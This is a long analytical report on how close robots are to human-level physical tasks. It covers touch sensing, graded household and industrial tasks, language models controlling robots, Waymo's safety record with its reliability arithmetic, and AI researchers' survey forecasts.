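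Robot hands as durable as human hands may be decades away. Brooks wrote that nobody had made jointed fingers strong and long-lasting enough for industry. One open-source hand in Pei's survey ran 10,000 cycles without failing, and another manufacturer claims more than 300,000 grasps. A worker who grasps something ten times a minute makes 4,800 grasps in an eight-hour shift, so those figures equal about two days and two months of daily shifts.

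Touch sensors still provide far less detail than skin. MIDAS, an academic robot hand with parts costing under $3,000, has 283 sensing points that each measure force in three directions, compared with the 17,000 receptors in a human hand. A robot may not need that many. Some robot hands can estimate when they make contact and how stiff an object is from the tension in their artificial tendons, without sensors in the skin. Brooks accepts that motors can supply part of the information but insists that some sensing has to happen where the hand meets the object.

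People have also begun to record touch, though on a small scale. Li and colleagues mention a dataset that combines video with touch for ten everyday tasks and 182 objects. Brooks himself praises a device from an MIT laboratory in which a person's gloved hand drives a robot hand mounted about ten centimetres away. The robot hand's sensors record contact while the person feels some of the force through the joints.

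Touch data lacks a common format. A photograph from one camera is useful to a model trained on photographs from another, but touch sensors differ in what they measure and where they sit. Pei finds little evidence so far that a model trained with one kind of sensor can use another, or that contact-heavy skills transfer between differently shaped hands without further training. Evidence on reliability over long periods is also scarce. Until there is a common format, each company may have to collect much of its touch data again whenever it redesigns its robot hand.

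### A test that would settle it

Holson's challenges looked like a good test in September 2025, and Brooks cited them as examples of what humanoids couldn't do. Physical Intelligence's quick progress on them is a reason for caution about long forecasts, but the company trained its robots specifically for those challenges.

A better test would combine Figure's unfamiliar homes with tasks that people do largely by feel, such as buttoning a stranger's shirt, or finding keys at the bottom of a bag and unlocking the door with them. Researchers would train two versions of the same robot on equal amounts of data, but only one version would have touch. If the version without touch matched people, Brooks would be wrong that dexterity requires touch data. If only the version with touch matched people, he would be right about that, but his timetable would depend on how fast companies can collect the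 data. If both versions failed and more data barely helped, the case that human-level dexterity is decades away would be much stronger.

The robot would also have to succeed almost every time. Testers would need to see about 300 successes in a row to be reasonably confident that it fails less than 1% of the time, because a robot that fails 1% of the time still has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without a mistake. Figure's robot failed in 53 of 140 attempts to fold towels.

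## What robots can do outside the laboratory

Some robots already do physical work for paying customers with hardly any errors. To find out which tasks have reached this point, Rivière and Denain graded fourteen tasks for Epoch AI in February 2026 (*Where Autonomy Works*). Five are industrial, six are household chores and three involve getting from one place to another. They counted only robots that act without human control, which excludes most robots in today's factories. Those repeat a fixed script, such as welding the same joint on thousands of car frames.

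### Five grades and four measures

For each task, Rivière and Denain looked at reliability, speed, cost and transfer to new objects and places. Reliability includes what a robot's failures look like, and cost includes operating limits, such as short battery life or the need to keep people out of the way. They consider transfer the main bottleneck, and they advise readers to assume that a robot lacks it unless its makers have demonstrated it. They then gave each task one of five grades:

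1. Early research: robots have done only fragments of the task, and nobody has proved the core skills even in controlled conditions.
2. Significant limits in the laboratory: robots have shown some of the skills, but under severe constraints.
3. Validated in the laboratory: robots have shown most of the skills fairly reliably in controlled conditions, so a company could consider using them.
4. Pilot deployment: robots do the task for real, in a few places or within narrow limits.
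5. Production deployment: robots do the task commercially, meet the safety and quality standards of the field, and have proved worth the money.

Robots typically take three to ten times as long as a person to do a task. Rivière and Denain think this matters less than it seems because a robot can work 20 hours a day, but the longer day makes up for only part of the gap. A robot can match a person's eight-hour shift if it takes 2.5 times as long, but one that takes four times as long does five hours' worth of human work a day. Speed matters less at home, where a robot can fold laundry while its owner is out.

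They also estimate that a $20,000 robot would pay for itself in about two years in a household that now spends $175 a week on a cleaner. The robot would have to do everything the cleaner does, and no robot can yet clean a whole kitchen.

### Eight tasks, and what has changed

Developers have published many new results since March 2026. Google DeepMind released two robot foundation models, Gemini Robotics 2 in July and Gemini Robotics 2.5 in November. *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, gives the newer model's success rates on several tasks. The table combines these with the Figure home trials and Sunday Robotics folding test described earlier. The grades come from Rivière and Denain, as do the success rates and speeds in the middle columns.

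| Task | Grade in February 2026 | Best success rate then | Speed against a person | Since March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking varied items in a warehouse | Production deployment | Over 99%, possibly 99.9% | Close to human | New setting: a humanoid picked car parts with 96% success |
| Sorting packages on a conveyor | Validated in the laboratory | Over 95% during one hour | About 4 times slower | No comparable new result |
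| Folding towels and clothes | Validated in the laboratory | 99.4% on napkins, 95% on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items such as jeans | 60% of human speed on napkins, at least 10 times slower on jeans | Improved: 99.1% of garments in a company's test, and 62% of four-towel loads in unfamiliar homes |
| Tidying a bedroom | Validated in the laboratory | No overall rate | Slow, with videos often sped up as much as tenfold | Better measured: 67% of beds made in unfamiliar homes, and 40% of living rooms cleared of toys |
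| Cleaning a kitchen | Significant limits in the laboratory | None for the whole task | About 40% slower at loading a dishwasher | Improved in parts: 75% at taking down a hanging cup, 52% at sweeping into a dustpan |
| Connecting cables inside a computer | Significant limits in the laboratory | 100% on four rigid connectors in the open, none inside a case | 27 seconds per connector | No comparable new result |
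| Assembling flat-pack furniture | Early research | None | Unknown | No comparable new result |
| Cooking simple meals | Early research | Unclear | 2.5 times slower at making a sandwich | Improved in parts: robots serve food with tongs |

None of the new results clearly earns a higher grade, because they come from developers' own tests and not from regular work. Folding comes closest. DYNA Robotics already had robots in commercial use that folded more than 200,000 towels for ten clients in three months, and 99% met the quality standard. Rivière and Denain held the grade down because a household robot would have to fold much more varied items.

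Some of the older figures are also less certain than they appear. The warehouse success rate comes from interviews with roboticists. The napkin record comes from a DYNA robot that folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours, or about one every 100 seconds. If the robot worked at 60% of human speed, a person would need a full minute to fold a napkin. The package-sorting grade applies to a demanding version of the task, in which a robot turns packages over and spreads out plastic ones so that a scanner can read them. Ambi Robotics' purpose-built machines have sorted packages commercially for years.

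A single success rate for housework means little because it depends on which tasks are tested. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports that robots failed about 88% of household tasks, according to Stanford's latest AI Index, an annual review of AI. The figure would have been very different if most of the tasks had involved napkins and towels.

### Controlled or forgiving surroundings

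Rivière and Denain conclude that autonomous robots work where people control the surroundings or where small errors do no harm. Warehouses are controlled in this way. Amazon's Vulcan, a robot arm that can pick up a bag of sweets without crushing it, works in a fixed spot away from people and calls for help when it can't handle an item. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from trucks, apparently faster than a person, but a worker has to bring it to the right place first. In both cases the employer removes most of the variety from the job before the robot starts.

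Small errors of position rarely matter to robots that move around without handling anything, which is why they do well even in places hostile to people. Underwater robots inspect pipes and cables commercially, driverless trucks haul ore in remote mines, and NASA's Ingenuity helicopter completed 72 flights on Mars. Road traffic is an exception, because a small mistake there can kill someone.

Homes are unpredictable and leave a robot little room for error. The owner may buy a new duvet, leave a shoe on the stairs or put a pan away half clean. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World* compares the problem to carrying a bowl of soup across a messy bedroom in the dark, where every step needs a new correction. Cooking also requires good timing, because overcooking pasta can't be undone.

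Variety makes a precise task such as lacing shoes harder for a robot. A Google DeepMind robot succeeded 70% of the time on an easy version of this task after learning from 2,000 demonstrations, but only 40% of the time on a messier version after learning from 3,000.

### A humanoid on the Mercedes-Benz line

The most prominent factory result of 2026 comes from controlled surroundings. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) reports that a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts with 96% success in a proof of concept on working Mercedes-Benz production lines. According to *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网科技, 2026), the robot, Apptronik's Apollo 2, worked at plants in Hungary and Germany, where it took metal brackets from bins of loose parts in the order the line needed them and placed them in the matching containers. Another model kept track of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the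 arms and hands.

The companies did not disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long the test lasted or whether the robot kept up with the line. A 96% success rate could mean 48 of 50 attempts or 960 of 1,000, but the smaller test would not rule out a true rate below 90%. If each bracket counted as an attempt, a set of ten would be complete and correct only 66% of the time (0.96¹⁰), and someone would have to check every set.

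The test provides some evidence that the robot could take one task from a practice area to a factory, but not that it could switch to another task once there. *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026) quotes Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, as saying that a few weeks of additional training improved the model considerably and that its performance fell only slightly when it moved to the real line.

Even a reliable robot might change car factories less than expected. Rivière and Denain describe a view that manufacturers have already divided their work between specialised machines and human judgement, which leaves few jobs where robots' lack of dexterity is the obstacle. The counterargument is that flexible robots would help smaller firms, which can't afford to build an assembly line around each product.

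### Why 95% suits a laundry but not an electrician

Suppose a laundry uses a robot to fold 400 garments a day, and the robot folds 95% of them correctly. A worker can spot the 20 or so bad folds at a glance and redo each one in 15 seconds, so fixing the robot's mistakes takes about five minutes a day.

Suppose a robot electrician rewires a house with 150 connections and gets 95% of them right. On average it will leave seven or eight bad ones, and the chance that it leaves none is 0.95¹⁵⁰, or about one in 2,200. A bad connection can look like a good one, work for months and then overheat inside a wall. Instruments can find a wire that is disconnected or in the wrong place, but they may miss one that is loose. An inspector would therefore have to check all 150 connections by hand, which could take much of the time the robot had saved. For 99% of such houses to have no bad connections, the robot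 could get no more than about one connection in 15,000 wrong.

A laundry can also put the robot at a table and bring it the same kind of towel all day, while an electrician finds different walls, pipes and old repairs in every house.

None of the fourteen tasks in Rivière and Denain's Epoch AI assessment is a skilled trade, but several involve skills that an electrician needs. The battery maker CATL says its humanoids plug connectors on flexible cables into battery packs with 99% reliability and at human speed. Flexible cables are hard for robots because they twist and sag. But each battery pack has the same sockets in the same places, and at the time of the assessment no robot had tried to connect the cables inside a cramped computer case. Most robots on building sites are specialised machines that do a single step, such as bricklaying or demolition.

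Ken Goldberg says in The Week's *The robot revolution* that people who expect android plumbers and cooks soon should "reset expectations". His example of something no robot can do, changing a light bulb, is no longer quite right. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that a robot with five-fingered hands unscrewed a bulb in 92% of attempts and installed one in 36%. If the two steps are independent, it would manage the whole change about a third of the time. Screwing a bulb in is probably harder because the robot has to line up the threads. The same robot tied a rubbish bag in 44% of attempts.

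Surgery is the hardest case to judge. Hospitals use many surgical robots, but surgeons steer the instruments, so the robots aren't autonomous. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University reported in 2025 that a robot trained by imitation had clipped and cut the duct and artery of the gallbladder without human help. It succeeded on all eight gallbladders, which came from dead pigs. The result is impressive because the task requires precision on soft, varied tissue. However, eight trials are too few to show high reliability, since even a robot that succeeds only 69% of the time has a 5% chance of succeeding in all eight. Dead tissue also doesn't bleed or move with the patient's breathing. A surgical robot needs to be as reliable as an electrician, with less chance to go back and fix a mistake.

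### Language models that control robots

In the autumn of 2026, general-purpose language models turned out to be good at controlling robots. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. By the fifth attempt, the results were very good.

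In a later, larger test, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave language models control of a simulated Unitree G1, a widely sold Chinese humanoid, on ten household and industrial tasks (*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, 2026). Each model practised each task five times and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes. Five practice runs are far fewer than the thousands of demonstrations used to train the shoe-lacing robot, and the new scenes required models to apply at least some of what they had learned to unfamiliar conditions.

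The test leaves out most of what makes handling objects hard in reality. A simulated cup has exactly the friction a programmer gave it, and a simulated motor doesn't wear out or overheat. The test uses ten scenes per task, and an average of 61% could also come from a model that does very well on six tasks and very badly on the others.

量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports a test on real robots by XDOF, a company that builds equipment for robot research. GPT-6.2 Astra controlled a two-armed robot through 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and succeeded 41.2% of the time on average, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. The newer model was the first to tie a knot in a rope and to spread out a crumpled T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in 143 attempts. People labelled every dropped object and collision, so the scores don't depend on the model's own reports.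 But the robots stood at fixed workstations, and even the best model failed in most of its attempts.

A language model can also supervise a robot foundation model instead of moving the arm itself. It reviews the robot's planned movements and decides whether to allow them. Anthropic found that this works far better than direct control by the language model. Supervisors helped on tasks the robot model couldn't do alone, but on tasks it could already do, even the best supervisors made the results slightly worse because they sometimes interfered with good movements.

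These results complicate Goldberg's argument about the missing 100,000 years of robot data. GPT-6.2 Astra learned to tie a knot that earlier models had failed to tie, even though it is a general-purpose model. Training on other kinds of data can apparently teach a robot some of the skills it needs, such as locating objects and predicting what will happen if it tilts a tray. It is less clear whether such training can teach it how a key should feel in a lock.

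### Are capable robots coming sooner than expected?

The case for a faster timetable rests mainly on how quickly robots have improved since September. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from many robot benchmarks. On five that the firm has tracked since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, then to 43% in the next three months. Performance on precision tasks did not measurably improve during that year but has improved sharply since. Language models now rank first and second in the firm's index, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots.

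Playground calculates that, at this pace, the best system would complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark within a year, at about $12 each. In the XDOF results, the odds of success (successes divided by failures) rose nearly threefold in two months, from 0.24 to 0.70. If they kept rising at that rate, the average success rate would reach about 94% after six more months and 99% after ten.

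Two measurements don't establish a trend, however, and the rise may reflect a one-off jump from connecting much better general models to robots. Playground, which sells evaluations of robot models, also notes that robots are still slow, most real-robot tasks remain unsolved, and the smartest systems cost the most to run. Even a benchmark score of 99% wouldn't show that a robot could cope in a home, because people put everything back in place between test attempts, while a robot in a home has to deal with the results of its earlier mistakes.

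Benjie Holson, who devised the household challenges described earlier, told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" robots that rely on sight alone. He had expected spreading peanut butter and turning a key to require a sense of force, but Physical Intelligence's robots did both without one. The company's engineers recorded more demonstrations instead.

Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *What is a humanoid robot?* (2026) cites an estimate that manufacturers shipped 16,500 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026, up 347% from about 3,700 a year earlier. Campbell (2026), in *The Robots Cometh*, expects modest machines such as the Unitree G1 to become the workhorses of a global change in how people work. But shipment figures are weak evidence of ability, since many of these humanoids go to laboratories or perform at events.

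The public has few ways to check what robots can do. *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (Newman, 2026) points out that anyone can try a chatbot, but almost nobody outside the industry can try a capable robot. A video may show the one success in a hundred attempts, in a room arranged to avoid difficulties. A person may also be controlling the robot. The Norwegian-American company 1X sells its Neo humanoid to households for $20,000, but *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (Компьютерра, 2026) reports that an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset controls it. A person is therefore still doing the housework, and the operator's wages add to the cost of the machine.

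Better evidence may come from the quarterly updates of Agility Robotics, which went public in November 2026 and whose humanoid robot, Digit, works shifts in warehouses. Black (2026), in *These Humanoid Robots Will Bring Clarity to All the Hype*, expects the updates to describe demand for the company's robots, how well they perform against human workers, and any safety or mechanical problems. Black writes that the newest robots charge faster and work longer between charges, but that their high price still discourages customers.

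## From first success to dependable service: the case of driving

Driving has one of the longest and most public records of automation of any physical task. The record shows how long it can take, after a machine first drives, before people can trust one to drive unsupervised.

Engineers rate automated cars on a scale from the standards body SAE International. As IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains, a Level 2 car steers and brakes while a person watches the road. A Level 4 car does all the driving without supervision, but only under certain conditions. A Level 5 car would cope with all conditions, and nobody has built one. (IIHS is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body.)

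### From a Munich freeway to half a million rides a week

Brooks begins *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* with a talk he heard in 1987, which showed a car driving itself on a freeway outside Munich. The later dates come from Brooks and IIHS, and the ride counts from eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* and Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

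| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1987 | Ernst Dickmanns's car drives on a freeway outside Munich |
| 2007 | The Urban Challenge, a contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA, makes self-driving cars look practical |
| 2009 | Google starts the project that becomes Waymo |
| 2012 | A Google car takes Brooks onto Highway 101 and safely back |
| 2020 | Waymo opens a taxi service without safety drivers to the public in Phoenix |
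| 2022–2024 | Waymo expands to San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin |
| May 2023 | 10,000 rides a week |
| April 2025 | 250,000 rides a week |
| November 2026 | More than 500,000 rides a week |

Public service without a safety driver (an employee ready to take the wheel) came 33 years after the Munich demonstration and eight years after Brooks's uneventful ride. Many people in the industry had expected it sooner. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) lists twenty forecasts about self-driving cars, mostly made by executives around 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and Brooks judged that none of them had come true.

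Forecasts made after the service was working were also wrong. Weekly rides grew 25-fold in the two years to April 2025, and eWeek calculated that at this rate they could reach a million by early 2026, but by November 2026 they had only about doubled since April 2025.

### Why the last errors take longest

Developers fix common errors first because they see them every day. Suppose a certain strange situation comes up once in ten million miles. A test fleet that has driven a million miles has only about a 10% chance of having met it, so its developers probably have no example to study. If there are a thousand such situations, a car meets one every 10,000 miles on average, or about once a year for a typical American driver.

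Brooks was outside his house on a steep street in San Francisco, where a delivery driver was unloading a nine-foot load that stuck out past the side of the truck. An empty Waymo came down the hill and tried three times to squeeze past, and Brooks made it back off by walking straight at it. He thinks any human driver would have understood the scene and turned round.

Simulation lets developers test their software on a rare event thousands of times without hurting anyone. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But developers can simulate only the situations they know about, and simulated people do only what their programmers expected.

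### How many miles prove that a car is safe

Even if a car has no errors left, its makers need a lot of driving to show it. Suppose a car causes some harm at a rate of r per mile, and each mile is independent. The chance of driving n miles without causing that harm is about e^(−rn). If this chance is below 5%, a clean record would be surprising, so testers can rule out that rate. Setting e^(−rn) = 0.05 gives rn = ln 20, or about 3. If the car causes none of that harm in n miles, the 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3/n.

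The table applies this rule to three kinds of harm. The first two human rates are Waymo's estimates for the places where it drives, and the third is a rounded national figure. The small fleet is a hypothetical group of 100 cars that average 25 miles an hour day and night. The large fleet drives four million miles a week, roughly the pace Waymo reported when it had passed 170 million miles.

| Harm | Human rate per million miles | Clean miles needed to show a lower rate | Time for 100 cars | Time at 4 million miles a week |
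|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | 2 weeks | 1.4 days |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | 8 months | 3.6 weeks |
| Death | About 0.01 | 300 million | 14 years | 17 months |

If one death occurs in n miles, the bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the car needs some 470 million miles to pass the test instead of 300 million.

A company needs a large fleet on public roads to prove that its cars rarely kill anyone, but regulators may want that proof before they allow a large fleet. Companies deal with this by expanding in stages and using less serious crashes as an early sign of how safe the cars are.

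The calculation also assumes that the car stays the same, but developers keep changing the software. Strictly, the mile count should restart with each new version. Waymo pools the miles from all its versions because separating them would leave too few for a useful comparison.

### The record in 2026

By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. By the company's own analysis, they had about 183 injury crashes, 82% fewer than the 1,024 that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the figures are about 3 for Waymo and 58 for human drivers. Waymo acknowledges that it still has too few miles to test deaths separately.

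Independent evidence supports this. IIHS examined about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers have over the same distance. Crashes serious enough that a person would normally report them to the police were 68% less frequent overall, but only 35% less frequent in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate for these crashes was 4% higher than the human rate. The researchers had to judge which incidents a person would have reported, so the 68% figure is less certain than the one for injury crashes.

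Waymo's comparisons cover only ordinary streets, because it has driven too little on freeways to compare its record there. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, after several had driven into active construction zones and one had tried to get past police holding back traffic. Waymo then stopped freeway rides across the country, for the second time in 2026. The company says nobody was hurt and no car hit anything.

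Waymo also issued two recalls, which are formal notices of a safety defect. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that they covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. One recall was for vehicles entering closed freeway lanes, and the other was for vehicles failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. One of the defects still had no fix by the end of November.

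These failures are consistent with the safety figures, because a car that enters a closed lane without hitting anyone doesn't add to the crash count. A fleet can crash far less often than human drivers and still make mistakes that a regulator won't accept.

### Remote staff and mapped streets

Waymo's cars have no driver on board, but people still help to run them. Brooks identifies three groups. Customer agents talk to passengers. Remote staff tell a car what to do when its software can't work it out, for example to turn left instead of right. Gig workers go to cars that need physical help, and earn about $20 for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open.

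Waymo replies that remote staff supply information while the car does the driving, and that an outside audit found its cars autonomous by the industry's standards. The cost of remote help depends on how often cars need it, which the companies don't publish. Brooks says people believe cars need help once every few miles.

Suppose a car averages 15 miles an hour and needs help every five miles, or every 20 minutes, and each request takes 30 seconds. One person could look after up to 40 cars. If something confused all the cars at once, so that each needed help every two minutes, the same person could handle only four.

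Something like this happened on 20 December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo said its cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent staff requests to confirm that it was safe to go, and these requests piled up while stationary cars blocked junctions. Testing one car at a time would not have revealed this problem. Waymo then changed the software so its cars could drive more decisively in a power cut.

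Maps also make the task easier. Analysts have pointed out that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). A detailed map shows the software where the lanes and signals should be, so it can focus on whatever moves or has changed. A construction closure is difficult partly because it makes the map wrong. The cities in Waymo's safety data also get little snow. Like the warehouse robots described earlier, these cars work well in surroundings that their operators have chosen.

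### Do other physical tasks have to wait as long?

Brooks estimates that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to become a solid laboratory demonstration. After that, he says, software usually takes twenty years or more to spread, hardware takes longer, and a technology reshapes the economy only after more than fifty years of use at scale. In *Deployment at scale takes decades*, he mentions his own contribution, forty years ago, to a field now central to drones and mobile robots. It took thirty years to start becoming practical.

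Brooks's example of very fast growth is SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, whose launches grew by 38% a year for eight years. At that rate, Waymo's fleet would take about 17 years to grow from 4,488 cars to a million. If it doubled every year, it would take about eight. The fleet has recently grown at close to that pace, from about 1,800 cars in August 2025, according to an estimate Brooks quotes.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's interview *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland also assumes that driverless cars' share of American ride-hailing trips will double every year, from about 0.27% in late 2024. He expects 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030, though one year without growth would roughly halve the 2030 figure. The median expert on the institute's panel expected 7.3% in 2027. Mayland suspects that the experts gave too little weight to factories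 and regulators.

Brooks can be too pessimistic. In 2018 he predicted that no driverless taxi service would pick people up and drop them off wherever they liked before 2032. By January 2025 he agreed that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", but he didn't count it as truly driverless because of the remote staff. It would count for someone who only wants to know when passengers can ride without a driver.

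Driving may also be a poor guide to other tasks, because driving errors can kill. A robot that ruins one towel in a hundred is only a nuisance, and 300 trials without an error are enough to show that its error rate is lower than that. Brooks's own products support this argument. A company he co-founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes, where a robot that gets stuck under a sofa does no harm. His current company's warehouse robots need no remote operators, because anyone nearby can grab a robot and redirect it.

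Some housework is dangerous, though. Suppose regulators wanted evidence that a home robot seriously injures someone less than once in a million hours. The robots would need to work three million hours without a serious injury, which would take a thousand of them, each working eight hours a day, about a year. Walking robots are also harder to stop safely. Industrial robots have a red button that cuts power to the motors, but a humanoid that loses power may fall on whoever pressed the button. Robots could therefore take over laundry long before they help frail people out of bed, even if both tasks needed the same dexterity.

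Another reply to Brooks is that robots can share what they learn. Each person has to learn to drive from scratch, but a company can copy an improvement to its whole fleet. The robot foundation models described earlier extend this sharing to different tasks and, to some extent, different machines. Mistakes spread in the same way, which is why Waymo had to recall all its cars. Sharing is also harder for touch than for driving, because robot hands and their sensors differ so much.

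New robots can also use parts that other industries have made cheap. *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale; Robot Demo Videos are Not Sufficient* (Brooks, 2025) credits smartphones for cheap cameras and electric scooters for strong motors and batteries. The engineers of 1987 had none of these, so the time driving has taken since then probably overstates how long a new kind of robot needs.

### Would AI researchers shorten the wait?

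The most ambitious reply is that AI will do the research. If AI replaces the best AI researchers in 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects, companies could set thousands of copies of it to work on robots, writing better simulators, designing hands and inventing training methods that need fewer demonstrations.

How much time AI would save by speeding up research depends on how much of the work is research. Suppose a home robot is twelve years away, with six years of research and six of building factories and running trials. If AI made the research ten times as fast and changed nothing else, the robot would still be 6.6 years away. If better research also halved the physical work, it would be 3.6 years away. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether better research can replace building and testing.

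Some physical limits are less restrictive than they sound. A robot hand must survive about 1.75 million grasps to last a year of daily shifts. At one grasp a second, day and night, a test takes about three weeks. Each redesign needs another test, but a company can test many designs side by side. Safety trials can also run in parallel, because the 3/n rule counts total miles or hours, regardless of how many machines share them.

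But running trials in parallel takes many machines, so factory capacity becomes the limit. AI can design a production line faster, but someone still has to order the parts, build the line and train the staff. Regulators and customers may also want to see a year of service before they trust a machine, and research can't shorten that year. AI could help most by getting more out of each trial. In TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 already does this better than experts, but those experiments run on computers.

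It isn't yet clear how much AI speeds up even research done on computers. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, though one new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend. DeepMind attributed that score to more computing power and organisational investment.

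Weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief technology officer, sounded more enthusiastic. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in recent gains (reported by The News International in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

Both statements could be true. If each advance is harder to find than the last, AI might contribute a great deal and still only keep progress on its old trend. The situation may also have changed between the two reports, or Kavukcuoglu may have been speaking loosely. The October report deserves more weight because it gives measurements. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed suggests that laboratories differ, though the estimate has a wide range. None of these figures measures research on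 robots, where testing a new idea also takes time to build and try the hardware.

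## What AI researchers forecast for particular tasks, and what happened

AI Impacts has asked AI researchers three times, in 2016, 2022 and 2023, when machines will be able to do particular tasks. Some of the dates the researchers gave have passed, and machines have already done some tasks that they expected to take decades. Comparing their forecasts with what happened shows how well they foresaw the order of automation.

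### How opinions become a date

The organisers of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI write to people who have recently published at leading machine learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the results of the 2016 round. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) describes the next round, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) covers that round and the one after it.

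| Round | People contacted | Responses | Response rate | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,634 | 352 | 21% | 32 |
| 2022 | About 4,271 | 738 | 17% | 32 |
| 2023 | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% | 39 |

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a related survey from 2019 with 296 respondents. Its organisers reworded many of the questions, so its dates don't belong in the same series.

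Each respondent considers four tasks, which produced about 250 estimates per task in 2023, compared with 24 to 52 in 2016. A task counts as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it in less than a year.

Half of the respondents say how many years until the task has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half give the chance that it will be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Either way, each answer consists of three pairs of a year and a probability.

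Take folding laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing store employee. In 2016 the median answers in the first format were 2, 5.5 and 10 years. Suppose one respondent gave exactly these answers. The analysts look for a smooth curve F(t), the chance that the task is feasible within t years, that passes as close as possible to the three points. They use the gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero on the day of the survey and climb towards 100%. One number, k, sets the curve's shape, and another, θ, stretches it over time. For k = 3 the formula is

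F(t) = 1 − e^(−u) × (1 + u + u²/2), where u = t/θ

With θ = 2, this gives 8% after 2 years, 52% after 5.5 years and 88% after 10 years, close to the respondent's answers. The curve reaches 50% after about 5.3 years.

Suppose another respondent gets the other format and gives the median answers for that format: 55% within 10 years, 95% within 20 and 99% within 50. A gamma curve with k = 4 and θ = 2.55 fits these answers well and reaches 50% after about 9.4 years. To combine the two forecasts, the analysts average the curves at every date. The average curve reaches 50% after about 7.1 years, and this would be the published forecast. The actual 2016 figure, based on 30 respondents, was 5.6 years.

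The two formats gave different results, though they should give the same ones. Grace (2017) reports that the median respondent thought AI would more likely than not be able to do 28 of the 32 tasks within ten years when asked in one format, but only 16 when asked in the other. Nobody knows which format produces better forecasts, so the analysts give them equal weight.

Averaging can also produce a date that few respondents would have chosen. For proving publishable theorems, the median answer in 2016 was 50 years in the first format and a 40% chance within 50 years in the other. The average curve reached 50% sooner, after 43.4 years (in 2059), probably because some very optimistic respondents raised it early on. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* gives 2066, which matches the median answer of 50 years. Pessimistic respondents push the average date later. In 2023 the analysts recorded "never"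 as 100 million years. If a fifth of respondents say "never", the average reaches 50% only when everyone else's curves average 62.5%.

A single date also doesn't show how much respondents disagree. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends showing the range that covers the middle half of respondents' curves.

### Fifteen forecasts and their outcomes

The table gives the year in which the average curve reaches 50%. For 2016, Grace and colleagues list the number of years for every task. The paper on the later rounds shows most dates only in charts, but the order of the tasks in the 2023 chart narrows them down. Respondents gave AI at least even odds of being able to fine-tune a language model by 2028, so every task earlier in the order also reaches 50% by then. AI Impacts puts the date for a bestselling novel at about 2030, and respondents gave all but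 six tasks even odds within ten years.

The preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) gives the number of years for those six tasks. One sentence in the preprint gives their number as four, but the journal version gives it as six.

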